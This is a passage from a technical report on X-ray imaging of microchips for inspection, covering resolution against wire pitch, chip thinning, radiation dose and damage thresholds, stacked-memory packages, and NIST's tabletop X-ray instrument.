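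The reconstruction extended slightly beyond the 40-micrometre region, and contrast faded towards its edge, where fewer of the angles overlapped. Holler and colleagues compared identical regions of the chip, one scanned as a pillar and the other flat. The flat scan was worse in the vertical direction, even after software filled in the missing cones. Since the 18.9 nm is an average over directions, vertical detail is probably coarser than that and horizontal detail somewhat finer.

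Researchers at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory, have imaged chips in two other ways. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *High-speed Three-dimensional Imaging at the Nanoscale via Fly-scan Ptycho-tomography*, describe an instrument that keeps the sample moving while the detector records up to 3,000 diffraction patterns per second. This saves the time other instruments take to stop and restart the stage. The instrument imaged a chip at 10 nm and clearly showed the gates and, in the bottom layer, lines 40 nm wide with a spacing of 90 nm. The researchers set this image beside one they had simulated from the chip's layout file.

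This was a single projection, so even a perfect match with the simulation would not show which layer each shape belongs to. Jiang and colleagues also report a three-dimensional resolution of 30 nm, but they measured it on copper sulphide particles, so it is weak evidence of how well the instrument would image a chip in three dimensions.

The Advanced Photon Source completed a major upgrade in 2025, and *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) contains one of the first chip images from the rebuilt ring. In this microscope, a hollow glass optic concentrates the X-rays on the sample, and a zone plate behind the sample forms a magnified image on the detector. Unlike ptychography, this method captures the whole field of view in each exposure and requires no phase retrieval. However, the zone plate, whose narrowest rings are 30 nm wide, limits the resolution.

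The researchers took about a minute to scan a 20 by 20 micrometre region of a chip 2 mm square and 0.2 mm thick, and they could make out 50 nm features. The pixels were 13.2 nm wide, almost the same as LamNI's, but the resolution was well over twice as coarse. The rotation axis was tilted by 20°, compared with 29° for LamNI, measured the same way. The smaller tilt roughly halves the missing cones, but X-rays have to cross almost three times the chip's thickness. The researchers chose 20° as a compromise.

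In the most recent flat-chip result, the PETRA III experiment in *BeST* imaged a "40 nm" STM32 microcontroller thinned from the back. The reconstructed region is about 42 micrometres square and 6 micrometres deep. The researchers turned the chip through 120°, leaving a third of all directions unmeasured, and did not tilt the axis. Their image shows the wires of the first metal layer and, below them, the plugs connecting them to the transistors.

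Reconstructing each projection separately, the usual procedure, failed on these data because errors in the scan positions made the projections inconsistent and the resulting volume too streaky to use. *BeST* instead fits a single three-dimensional object to all the diffraction patterns at once. Selected edges in the result are about 23 nm wide. This figure applies only to those edges and isn't directly comparable with a Fourier shell correlation estimate. The software also favours smooth areas with sharp borders, which may make edges look sharper than the measurements alone justify.

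All of these results needed a synchrotron. The laboratory instrument in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) can image wiring with 160 nm features. According to the paper, synchrotrons should remain faster and offer higher resolution.

### Resolution compared with pitch

To separate neighbouring wires, an image needs at least two resolution elements per pitch, one for the wire and one for the gap. This assumes that the resolution is half the period of the finest visible pattern, as it is for the 18.9 nm result. Noise raises the requirement in practice. The last column of the table gives the number of elements per pitch for each chip.

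| Experiment | Chip | Region imaged | Resolution | Finest wire pitch | Elements per pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Light Source, 2017 | "110 nm" detector chip | Pillar, 10 µm wide | 35 nm | about 300 nm | 9 |
| Swiss Light Source, 2017 | "22 nm" Intel Pentium | Pillar, 10 µm wide | 14.6 nm | 80 nm | 5.5 |
| Swiss Light Source, 2024 | "7 nm" AMD Ryzen | Pillar, under 5 µm wide | 4 nm | 40 nm | 10 |
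| Swiss Light Source, 2019 | "16 nm" logic chip | Flat, 40 µm across | 18.9 nm | 64 nm | 3.4 |
| Advanced Photon Source, 2020 | Chip with 40 nm lines | Single projection | 10 nm (two-dimensional) | 90 nm | 9 |
| Advanced Photon Source, 2025 | Chip with 50 nm features | Flat, 20 × 20 µm | 50 nm | not stated | – |
| PETRA III, 2026 | "40 nm" microcontroller | Flat, 42 × 42 µm | about 23 nm (edge width) | about 140 nm | 6 |

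The pitches for the Intel, "16 nm" and "7 nm" chips are commonly published values for the manufacturing process, assuming TSMC's version for the "16 nm" chip. The pitches for the "110 nm" and "40 nm" chips are rough values for processes of that kind. The 90 nm figure is the spacing Jiang and colleagues give for the lines they resolved.

The sharpest three-dimensional flat scan had a resolution of 18.9 nm, or 3.4 resolution elements per 64 nm pitch, which was enough to separate the lowest wires of a "16 nm" chip. In the Kirin 9030, whose lowest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, the same resolution would give only 1.7 elements per pitch, and the wires would blur together. Metal 1 and Metal 2, with pitches of 38 and 40 nm, are almost exactly at the limit of two elements per pitch, and Metal 3, at 44 nm, is barely above it. From Metal 4 upwards the pitch is at least 80 nm, coarser than the 64 nm wiring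 that the flat scan resolved. Flat scanning as Holler and colleagues demonstrated it should therefore work for most of the Kirin's 14 layers but fail, or nearly fail, in the lowest few, which contain the wiring inside the standard cells.

At 4 nm resolution, the Kirin's lowest wires would have eight resolution elements per pitch, and the 10 nm gaps between them would be two or three elements wide. Nobody has yet shown this resolution on a flat chip. Going from 18.9 to 4 nm means about 100 times as many voxels for the same volume. According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number of photons needed for a given volume grows as the inverse fourth power of the resolution, so it would increase by a factor of about 500.

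The first metal layer of SKY130 has a 280 nm pitch. The flat scan at 18.9 nm would give about 15 elements per pitch, and even the one-minute scan at 50 nm would give between five and six.

### What a given resolution settles

The easiest task is detecting whether a wire exists. Copper contrasts strongly with its insulator, so an isolated wire can leave a faint, blurred trace even if it is narrower than the resolution. In dense wiring these traces overlap, so the image must resolve the pitch to separate the wires. Detecting small faults requires still finer resolution. A stray metal bridge across one of the Kirin's 10 nm gaps should be visible at 4 nm resolution but not at 18.9 nm, where the two wires already look like one.

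Vertical sharpness matters as much as horizontal when inspecting a via, because its ends must touch the wires above and below. The pillar scans were equally sharp in every direction and revealed imperfect vias in the Intel chip. A flat scan gives weaker evidence of contact because of the missing cones, although the loss is smallest in the finest wiring. At LamNI's tilt, wiring that repeats every 64 nm still allows vertical detail with periods down to about 35 nm, slightly finer than the 38 nm the scan could resolve anyway. A thin break under a wide power line could therefore be harder to see than one in the finest wiring.

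Transistor fins are harder to image than their size suggests because they are made of silicon and stand in silicon dioxide. X-ray phase shifts depend mainly on electron density, which differs by only about 6% between these two materials. Copper has roughly three and a half times the electron density of silicon dioxide, so a fin produces about one-fortieth of the phase contrast of a copper wire of the same thickness. If the required exposure grows with the inverse square of the contrast, as it does for absorption, seeing the fin equally clearly takes well over a thousand times as many photons. Fins are easier to see where the gate crosses them. In recent chips the gate is metal and wraps over the fins, so each fin appears there as a notch in a much denser material.

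Showing the outline of a gate or a whole transistor requires several resolution elements across it. At 14.6 nm resolution, the Intel chip's 34 nm transistors were just over two elements high, which is enough to show that a transistor is present but not its exact shape. According to Physics Today, about 15 nm is too coarse for the transistors in current chips. It is also too coarse for the materials inside the finest wires. Manufacturers line copper wires with a barrier layer and are exploring cobalt and ruthenium to replace the copper. Levi and Aeppli estimate that telling these materials apart will require a resolution better than 10 nm.

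Even 4 nm is coarse for the newest transistor designs, in which the gate surrounds the silicon on all sides. In the prototypes in *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors*, the silicon channel is 5 nm thick, only slightly more than the resolution of the record X-ray image. That resolution is too coarse to measure the channel's thickness, let alone its surface roughness. The researchers measured the roughness with electron ptychography, which can locate individual atoms. However, electrons penetrate much less material than X-rays. According to Tom's Hardware, a transmission electron microscope can image to a depth of 10 to 30 nm, compared with up to 5 micrometres for the X-ray method, so an inspector would have to cut a very thin slice from the chip to use one.

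## Preparing the chip, and whether it survives

Researchers call X-ray imaging of chips non-destructive because the beam leaves the wiring in place, so they can scan the chip again or check it with an electron microscope. An inspector who wants to put the inspected chip into service also needs it to still work. Both the preparation and the X-rays may damage it.

### Unpacking, cutting and thinning

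Researchers normally remove the package first, because its copper layers would block much of the beam. At 10 keV, copper has a penetration depth of only about 5 micrometres, compared with about 130 for silicon. In its guide to radiation tests at about this energy, the standards organisation ASTM advises that laboratories must normally use bare or opened chips because the X-rays penetrate so little.

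The Intel Pentium came from a local shop and cost about $50. Levi and Aeppli explain that cutting a pillar out of it greatly simplified the experiment, because the X-rays then crossed less than half their penetration depth at every angle of rotation.

To image a chip flat, researchers instead remove silicon from the back, where most chips have no wiring. The Paul Scherrer Institute group did this for an early two-dimensional scan of its own "110 nm" detector chip. Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe (2021), in *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits*, report that the group etched the back until the chip was 10 micrometres thick. Scanning an area of 500 by 290 micrometres at a resolution of 40 nm then took 70 minutes. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching*, give the thickness as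 40 micrometres for what appears to be the same sample.

| Scan | Preparation after unpacking | Thickness left |
|---|---|---|
| "110 nm" detector chip, two-dimensional | Etched from behind | 10 µm |
| "110 nm" detector chip and "22 nm" Intel Pentium, 2017 | Cylinder cut out with an ion beam | 10 µm wide |
| "65 nm" test chip, 2017 | None at first, then polished from behind | 300 µm, then 240 µm |
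| "32 nm" memory chip, 2017 | Upper wiring layers polished away in one spot | about 130 µm |
| "16 nm" logic chip, 2019 | Polished from behind | 20 µm |
| "7 nm" AMD Ryzen, 2024 | Pillar cut out | under 5 µm wide |

The pillars could never work as chips again, but thinning is less drastic. Manufacturers grind the memory dies used beside AI processors to between 30 and 50 micrometres, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, an illustrated guide to packaging. Those dies work, but the rest of the stack supports them. Deng and colleagues warn that thinning a large area makes a chip fragile and harder to cool when it runs. A processor polished to 20 micrometres would probably need a new support before anyone could package it.

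Polishing the back of a chip that has power wiring there, such as one made on Intel's 18A process, would remove part of the circuit. An inspector would have to thin it from the front instead, where its supporting silicon is.

### Leaving the silicon in place

A standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick, and practically none of the photons used in the Swiss Light Source scans, at about 6 keV, would cross that much silicon. Penetration depth grows roughly as the cube of the photon energy, so photons with moderately more energy penetrate much deeper. The table gives the share of photons that cross silicon at right angles, calculated from its standard absorption coefficients.

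| Photon energy | Penetration depth | Through 20 µm | Through 240 µm | Through 775 µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 keV | about 30 µm | 54% | 0.06% | practically none |
| 10 keV | about 130 µm | 85% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 15 keV | about 415 µm | 95% | 56% | 15% |

Laminography needs more penetrating X-rays, because LamNI's tilt makes the path through the silicon 2.1 times as long, which reduces the 15% transmission figures to about 2%.

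Harder X-rays also produce less contrast. To estimate the trade-off, Deng and colleagues calculated how many photons an image needs in each resolution element to show a copper feature of thickness *t* behind silicon of thickness *T*. In its simplest form, the result is

*N* ≈ (25/8π²) × (*λ*/(*t* Δ*δ*))² × exp(*μT*),

where Δ*δ* is the difference in *δ* between copper and silicon. The 25 is the square of 5, the signal-to-noise ratio that people conventionally need to recognise a feature. (The paper prints the exponent as 2*μT*, but its own worked example fits *μT*.)

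Raising the energy from 6.2 to 10 keV makes the middle term about 2.6 times larger, because the feature shifts the phase less. But for 240 micrometres of silicon, it also shrinks the exponential term from about 1,800 to 7, so the scan needs roughly a hundred times fewer photons overall. The LamNI group had thinned its chip to only 20 micrometres of silicon. At that thickness the two effects almost exactly cancel, so harder X-rays would not have helped.

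Deng and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 keV for silicon at least 200 micrometres thick, and tested 10 keV at the Advanced Photon Source. Their first sample was a "65 nm" test chip with eight copper layers, which they scanned straight after removing it from its package. The circuit was easy to see through 300 micrometres of silicon, but stripes crossed the image. They suspected scratches on the back of the silicon, since a scratch changes the thickness and therefore the X-rays' phase. After they polished away 60 micrometres and scanned a nearby region, the large stripes were gone. An inspector who leaves the silicon in place may still have to polish its surface.

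The unpolished chip's image also contained fringes about 210 nm apart. These came from features well out of focus, probably on the far surface of the silicon. Waves from a surface 300 micrometres away should produce fringes about √(*λz*) = 193 nm apart, close to the observed spacing.

The paper's title and abstract suggest a resolution better than 20 nm through thick silicon, but the direct measurement came from a second chip, an SK Hynix memory chip about 130 micrometres thick. The researchers had polished a shallow hollow into its front, which removed the upper wiring and exposed different layers at different points. In an area with only the thinnest layers left, they could see lines 32 nm wide, and the edges of one line were 11.6 nm wide. They did not have enough beam time to record two independent images and compare them by Fourier correlation. For the "65 nm" chip, their formula predicts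 a resolution of 18 nm from the exposure they used.

All of these images were single projections. The one-minute laminography scan at the Advanced Photon Source in 2025 produced a three-dimensional image through almost 0.6 mm of chip, but at a much coarser resolution than the scan of the chip polished to 20 micrometres.

### How radiation changes a transistor

X-rays damage a chip by depositing energy in it. The dose is the energy absorbed per unit of mass, measured in gray (Gy). One gray is one joule per kilogram, or 100 rad, an older unit that electronics engineers still use.

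The most sensitive parts of a transistor are its oxide layers, which insulate the gate from the silicon. *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits* (Dogan, Alam and colleagues, 2015) explains how X-rays affect them. An absorbed photon knocks electrons loose in the oxide and leaves behind positive charges called holes. Some electrons and holes recombine. The remaining electrons soon escape, but the remaining holes move slowly towards the silicon, and some become trapped near the boundary.

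The trapped positive charge acts like a small voltage permanently applied to the gate, which shifts the threshold voltage at which the transistor switches. An n-type transistor turns on with a positive gate voltage, so the charge lowers its threshold and more current leaks through when it should be off. A p-type transistor turns on with a negative gate voltage, so the charge makes it harder to turn on. Radiation also creates defects at the boundary itself, which change the thresholds further and make switching less sharp. A circuit may slow down, use more power or stop working, even though every wire and transistor is still in place.

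The amount of trapped charge is proportional to the oxide's thickness, so the very thin gate oxides in newer chips trap less. Thicker oxides remain elsewhere in these chips, for example between neighbouring transistors. Flash memory is also vulnerable because it stores data as charge on an isolated piece of conductor, and radiation can remove that charge. A chip that keeps its program in flash may therefore lose the program during a scan.

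### The dose of a high-resolution scan

Deng and colleagues exposed each square nanometre to 2,600 photons of 10 keV. Multiplying this by the photon energy and by silicon's absorption per unit of mass gives a dose of about 14 million gray at the surface where the beam enters. If the beam passes through 240 micrometres of silicon before reaching the circuit, the circuit receives about 2 million gray. Turning the back of the chip towards the beam can therefore reduce the damage considerably, and the detector still receives the same number of photons.

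In principle, a three-dimensional scan needs no larger dose than a flat image like this one. For LamNI's 18.9 nm scan, the formula gives a minimum of about 5 million gray. Real scans can use far more. *Ab initio nonrigid X-ray nanotomography* (Odstrcil, Holler and colleagues, 2019) reports 380 million gray for a ptychographic scan of a beetle's scale with 14 nm voxels, and 90 million for a similar, frozen sample. The scale has much weaker contrast than copper wiring, so it needs a larger dose for an equally clear image.

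Ordinary chips tolerate very little radiation. *Minimising radiation doses*, a guide for manufacturers who inspect circuit boards with X-rays, lists approximate damage thresholds of 150 to 700 gray for microprocessors and 50 to 150 gray for flash memory. It notes that exceeding a threshold makes failures more likely across a production run, so an individual chip may survive.

A recent test of an AI chip is consistent with these figures. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) exposed Google's Trillium TPU to a proton beam to see whether it could work in orbit. Its stacked memory began to show irregularities after 20 gray. All the other tests still ran correctly at 150 gray, the highest dose the researchers tried.

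Designers can make chips much more resistant to radiation. Hardened chips for spacecraft commonly tolerate 1,000 to 10,000 gray. Some chips for the particle detectors at CERN must withstand about 10 million gray over ten years at −15 °C.

| Dose in gray | Chip or scan |
|---|---|
| 20 | First irregularities in the TPU's stacked memory |
| 50–150 | Damage threshold for flash memory |
| 150–700 | Damage threshold for microprocessors |
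| 1,000–10,000 | Common tolerance of hardened spacecraft chips |
| 10 million | Design requirement for chips in CERN detectors |
| 2–14 million | Deng and colleagues' scan, depending on the side facing the beam |
| 90–380 million | Odstrcil and colleagues' scans of beetle scales |

Even with its silicon side towards the beam, a microprocessor would receive about 3,000 to 14,000 times its threshold dose in a scan like that of Deng and colleagues. An unpowered chip should tolerate a somewhat higher dose than these thresholds suggest, because more of the electrons and holes recombine when there is no voltage across the oxide, but the dose it tolerates is unlikely to be several thousand times higher. Scanning only a security module would spare the rest of the die, but the module would still receive the full dose.

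Odstrcil and colleagues note that the dose follows the same inverse fourth-power rule as the number of photons, so chips with coarser features are much easier to image without damage. The "130 nm" chip that Nakamura and colleagues imaged, for example, has copper wires 160 nm wide. Scaled from Deng and colleagues' exposure, the dose for imaging such wires at 80 nm resolution would be about 36,000 gray, or 5,000 gray with the silicon side towards the beam. The lower dose is within the range that hardened spacecraft chips can tolerate. At 160 nm resolution, which would only just separate neighbouring wires, the lower dose falls to about 350 gray, within the range of damage thresholds for ordinary microprocessors.

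SKY130 would need a larger dose than you would expect from the width of its wires, because they are aluminium. Aluminium's electron density is less than 20% above that of silicon dioxide, so it has about one-fifteenth of copper's contrast. An aluminium wire therefore needs about 200 times the dose of a copper wire of the same thickness. If the states commissioning a verification chip want to use it after scanning, copper wiring and radiation hardening may matter as much as a coarse pitch.

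### Deformation during the scan

A large enough dose also deforms the sample, which blurred the reconstruction of the beetle scale. Odstrcil and colleagues recorded the projections in three interleaved sets, each covering the full range of angles, so that they could track the deformation from one set to the next. Correcting for it improved the resolution from 53 to 27 nm. *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* reports that raising the dose from 84 to 380 million gray left the resolution at about 70 nm, and that the resin around the tissue deformed.

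Silicon and metal are much more stable than resin, which is one reason the 4 nm image of the AMD chip was possible. The insulator is a greater concern because in many modern chips it contains carbon and tiny pores around the finest wires, and radiation can shrink such materials. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) reports that flat samples are significantly more stable than isolated pillars, and that the reconstruction can allow for small deformations. Allowing for them makes the image sharper but does not restore the chip to its original shape.

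### Evidence from chips tested afterwards

No published experiment appears to have shown a chip working after an X-ray scan fine enough to resolve its lowest wiring. Deng and colleagues write that leaving the silicon in place should allow a chip to keep working, but they report no electrical test after the scan. In 2025, Aidukas and colleagues listed the ability to image intact dies among the advantages of X-rays, but described imaging chips while they run as a future possibility. They also plan to reduce the dose by recording data in ways that suit a chip's layered structure.

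Dogan and colleagues did test chips after tomography at a much coarser resolution. Their laboratory X-ray machine showed details of about a micrometre, enough to reveal a counterfeit chip's bond wires or a cracked die. They tested 12 flash memories from "400 nm" and "150 nm" processes, and two kinds of reprogrammable logic chip from "90 nm" and "45 nm" processes. They left the chips unpowered during the exposures.

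After each exposure of the flash memories, the researchers checked whether they could still read, write and erase the data, and timed how long erasing took. They built ring oscillators in the logic chips. These are loops of inverting circuits whose frequency shows how fast the transistors switch. No chip failed permanently within about two hours of exposure, the time needed to check for counterfeits. With further exposure, the older flash memories took much longer to erase and eventually failed, while the newer flash memories and the logic chips showed only minor degradation.

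This is encouraging for a coarse inspection of a whole package. However, improving the resolution from 1 micrometre to 20 nm multiplies the required dose by about 6 million under the fourth-power rule. Surviving the first kind of scan is therefore almost no evidence that a chip would survive the second.

*X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026) describes fault-finding experiments on newer chips, in which researchers aimed a narrow X-ray beam at parts of a chip and watched how its behaviour changed. The ring oscillators slowed cumulatively as the dose grew, even with gate-all-around transistors. The researchers used this effect to trace a fault in an advanced chip to particular cells, but an inspector wants to avoid it. William Lo of NVIDIA has presented a similar technique, and according to an account of the talk in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*,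 engineers still need to work out how to recover the irradiated transistors.

Heat might repair some of the damage by freeing trapped charge. In *Nanofocused X-Ray Beam To Reprogram Secure Circuits*, Anceau, Bleuet and colleagues used a synchrotron beam to alter individual transistors in a microcontroller made on a 350 nm process. An hour at 150 °C restored the transistors' normal behaviour. But a scan would irradiate every transistor in its path, and if even a small fraction failed to recover, that could ruin a chip with billions of them. Heating also would not reverse a change in the insulator's shape or restore data lost from flash memory.

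A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could measure a group of identical chips electrically, scan some of them at different doses, heat half of the scanned chips and then measure the whole group again. They would then need to run the chips that still work for months, since a chip that passes a test on the first day may still wear out early. Until someone does this, an inspector should treat a chip scanned at high resolution as unfit for further use, even if it looks undamaged.

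### Stacked memory and packages with several dies

Packages that contain several dies make both penetration and dose harder to manage. In a typical AI processor, a computing die and several stacks of memory sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. According to Silicon Almanac, the current memory standard, HBM4, allows up to 16 memory dies in a stack 775 micrometres high. Copper connections called through-silicon vias run vertically through the dies, and in one reference design they are 5 micrometres wide and 50 micrometres deep.

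If the stack were pure silicon, it would transmit 15% of 15 keV photons from top to bottom. Far fewer would get through along a via, because 50 micrometres of copper transmits only about 4%, and the vias in adjacent dies may line up. Tilting the stack helps because the beam then crosses each via nearly sideways, but it also lengthens the path through the silicon. Every projection would combine the wiring of all the dies, most of it far outside the depth of field.

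*Multislice imaging of integrated circuits by precession X-ray ptychography* (2018) reports scanning a circuit from nine angles to separate two layers about 1.4 micrometres apart, and reconstructing each layer at a resolution of about 10 nm. The paper suggests using the method on stacked chips around 100 micrometres thick without laborious preparation. A full HBM4 stack is almost eight times as thick and may contain 16 circuits, each with several layers of wiring.

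Scanning one die in a stack also irradiates the dies above and below it. Memory was the part of Google's TPU most sensitive to radiation, so an inspector checking the logic under a memory stack might destroy the memory first. X-rays can reach that logic. In the 2026 fault-finding experiments, the beam disturbed a working die at the bottom of a stack, though this took longer than with an exposed die.

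Imaging each die before assembly would be easier. Memory dies are already thin enough by then that about three-quarters of 10 keV photons would pass through them, so they wouldn't need further grinding. But the inspectors would have to make sure nobody swapped a die before the package was sealed, and the dies would still have to survive the X-ray dose. A verification chip designed as a single die, without stacked memory, would avoid most of these difficulties.

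## Laboratory X-ray instruments and the IARPA RAVEN programme

Synchrotrons are scarce, and using one usually means taking the chip to someone else's facility. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has worked with Sandia National Laboratories on a much smaller instrument for imaging chips. It takes up 1.65 by 1.30 metres of floor and is 2 metres tall. Its name changed from NSENSE to TOMCAT and then to MINT, according to *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024), a review of the type of detector the instrument first used.

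### An X-ray source on the back of the chip

The instrument takes shadow pictures with an X-ray source that almost touches the circuit. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope*, the published version of their 2022 paper. They coated the back of a "130 nm" copper chip with 100 nm of platinum and aimed the beam of a scanning electron microscope at the coating. The electrons hit a spot about 80 nm wide and spread slightly inside the platinum, so the X-rays come from a spot about 100 nm wide. The X-rays pass through the circuit to a detector on the other side. The stage moves the chip under the beam to cover a larger area and turns it to record other angles.

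A shadow grows as the object approaches the source. If the source is a distance *S*_F from a wire and *S*_D from the detector, the magnification is *M* = *S*_D/*S*_F. In the latest version of the instrument, this is

*M* = 256 mm / 10.26 µm ≈ 25,000.

Each pixel of the detector is 75 micrometres wide and therefore covers only 3 nm of the circuit. The instrument needs no X-ray lens.

The image is much coarser than 3 nm because the source is not a point. X-rays from opposite sides of the spot cast slightly displaced shadows of the same wire. The displacement, measured on the chip, is *s*(1 − 1/*M*), where *s* is the width of the spot. At such a high magnification this is almost equal to *s*, so neither smaller pixels nor a more distant detector would sharpen the image.

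The 100 nm figure also describes only the bright core of the spot. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) simulated the source and found that half of the X-rays start more than 115 nm from its centre, and a few start almost a micrometre away. Their reconstruction software, TomoScatt, corrects for this by treating the spot as 200 points.

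### Thinning the chip

The high magnification depends on removing nearly all the silicon between the platinum and the wiring, and the researchers left 8.6 micrometres. With the full wafer thickness of 775 micrometres, the magnification would fall to about 330 and each pixel would cover more than 200 nm of the circuit.

Nakamura and colleagues also thinned the chip from the front, polishing the surface and using an ion beam to remove the upper wiring. This left three layers of wires and three of vias, with a total thickness of 3.32 micrometres. They glued this side to a sheet of glassy carbon for support and ground down the silicon on the other side. Finally, they added tungsten marks for tracking the chip's position, a thin layer of chromium to help the platinum stick, and the platinum itself.

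The researchers said that removing the upper wiring made the scan faster but was not strictly necessary. An inspector would need to examine those layers before discarding them. Leaving them in place would put more metal in the path of the X-rays and lower the magnification in the layers furthest from the source.

Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* that the chip stops working during preparation. The prepared sample can be reused, and the team later rescanned it with a new detector.

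### Superconducting detectors

Some electrons pass through the platinum and produce X-rays deeper in the chip, over a wider area. These X-rays would blur the image. The designers planned to exclude them by measuring the energy of each photon and keeping only platinum's emission near 9.4 keV.

The instrument used an array of 240 transition-edge sensors, which are metal films cooled to about 0.13 degrees above absolute zero. At this temperature each film is on the edge between superconducting and normal behaviour. An absorbed photon warms the film slightly, which sharply increases its electrical resistance. The photon's energy is calculated from the size of this increase, to within about 18 electronvolts.

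Levine and colleagues report that collecting the data with these sensors took 20 days. The refrigerator could keep the sensors cold enough for about 18 hours and then needed roughly four hours to recover, so the researchers recorded one angle a day. The stage drifted by an average of 15 nm during each exposure of about 45 seconds, and checking its position added some 20 seconds per exposure. The researchers had to repeat some scans in which the stage had drifted unusually far.

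The resulting image agreed with the chip's layout file, which the software had not used. It also contained many metal squares, about 0.7 micrometres wide, that are not in the file. The factory adds these squares as fill to keep each layer even during polishing. An inspector comparing a chip with its layout file would therefore need to know what fill to expect.

In the lowest layer of vias, the software wrongly merged some neighbouring vias. The reconstruction had 7.5 million voxels but only 2.6 million measurements, so the software had to rely partly on assumptions. One was that values rarely alternate between high and low over short distances, but they do across a row of separate vias. In an inspection, a similar error could hide a gap or show a connection that does not exist.

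The energy measurements helped to identify materials. The lowest vias were hard to see with photons of 9.1 to 10.1 keV, but became prominent when the researchers added photons of 5.4 to 6.4 keV. Copper does not gain contrast this way, so the vias had to be another metal, probably tungsten or tantalum.

However, the sensors were more precise than their original purpose required. The researchers got essentially the same image when they used every photon between 9.1 and 10.1 keV instead of only platinum's emission. This raised the number of usable photons from 600 million to 1 billion. According to their simulations, 87% of the photons in this range came from the platinum anyway.

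### The photon-counting camera

The team first tried to speed up the instrument with more sensors. Szypryt and colleagues expected an array of 3,000 faster sensors to make imaging up to 60 times faster. A first stage had 992 channels, of which 818 worked; Szypryt, Nakamura and colleagues describe it in a companion paper to Levine's. Nakamura and colleagues estimated that using an ordinary commercial X-ray camera instead would make imaging about 850 times faster, if the aim was still to resolve 160 nm features.

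Fonseca, Levine and colleagues tested such a camera in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). In these cameras, a silicon layer converts each photon into a small electric charge, and a counter behind each pixel registers the charge. The camera has about a thousand times the combined area of the 240 sensors. It catches roughly 90 times as many of the X-rays, even though it is more than three times as far from the source. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from using photons of nearly all energies.

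| | Superconducting sensors | Photon-counting camera |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 240 | 4.5 million |
| Distance from source | about 75 mm | 256 mm |
| Magnification | about 7,000 | about 25,000 |
| Stage angles | 12, from −37.5° to 45° | 7, from −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Photons used | 1 billion | over 40 billion |
| Recording time | 210 or 240 hours | just over 10 hours |

The new scan covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres of the same chip. The paper gives the earlier scan's length as about 240 hours in its introduction and 210 hours in its results. Both are plausible, since twelve angles at 18 hours each take 216 hours, and dividing the number of photons by the average detection rate gives about 250 hours.

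On either figure, the camera collected about 40 times as many photons in about a twentieth of the time, so the paper claims an 800-fold speed-up. The practical gain is smaller because the scan collected more photons than it needed. The researchers found that less than two hours of data would have given an image of comparable quality, which is still more than a hundred times faster than the first scan. When NIST announced the instrument in April 2023, a scan took about three weeks and the team hoped to reduce this to less than an hour.

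These times exclude preparing the chip and reconstructing the image. Reconstruction takes about an hour on a workstation if the software treats the source as a point, and about 24 hours on a computing cluster if it models the source's real shape.

The camera's width also lets it record a limited three-dimensional view while the chip stays still, because it receives X-rays that cross the chip over a range of 33.5°. The seven stage angles widen this range to 78.5°, compared with 180° for complete tomography. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that detail is coarser in depth than across the chip by a factor of 1/sin(*θ*/2), where *θ* is the total range. This factor is 3.5 for one stage angle and 1.6 for all seven.

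The reported resolution is 75 to 80 nm, measured as a full period. The reconstruction used voxels 40 nm wide, which cannot show a pattern with a period shorter than 80 nm. The result is therefore at the limit of the voxel grid, and part of the sharpness may come from the software's assumptions. The better evidence is that the chip's narrowest wires, at 160 nm, are clearly separate in the image.

### Finer circuits and other metals

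Scan time rises steeply as resolution improves. The number of photons needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the resolution figure, and Levine and colleagues point out that shrinking the source also reduces its photon output, at least as fast as the square of that figure. Scan time therefore grows as at least the inverse sixth power. Halving the resolution figure would make a two-hour scan take at least 64 times as long, or more than five days.

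A brighter electron beam would offset some of this. Fonseca and colleagues expect an improved electron microscope to make the resolution twice as fine. But Nakamura and colleagues warn that below about 100 nm the platinum has to be thinner, so it stops fewer electrons. More of the X-rays then come from elsewhere in the chip, which would make measuring photon energies important again.

They propose replacing the continuous platinum layer with tiny pieces of one or more metals. Each metal emits X-rays at its own energies, so the detector could pick out those from a particular piece. The size of the piece would then determine the resolution, even if the electron beam were wider than the piece. With several metals, the instrument could record several shadows at once.

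X-rays also diffract too much to cast a simple shadow of very small details. For a source 10 micrometres from the wiring, this happens at about √(*λz*) = 35 nm, and the software would then have to calculate the diffraction. The lowest wires of the Kirin 9030 are narrower than this, so the instrument cannot image them in its current form.

Wires like those in the "130 nm" test chip are a realistic target, but only if they are copper. The instrument relies on absorption, and at 9.4 keV aluminium absorbs only slightly more than silicon dioxide. Aluminium's contrast is about one-sixtieth of copper's, based on standard absorption coefficients. Since the exposure grows with the inverse square of the contrast, SKY130's aluminium wires would need roughly 4,000 times the exposure of copper wires of the same thickness. A scan that takes two hours for copper would take almost a year for aluminium. Lower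 photon energies would improve the contrast, but fewer photons would get through the silicon.

### Commercial X-ray microscopes

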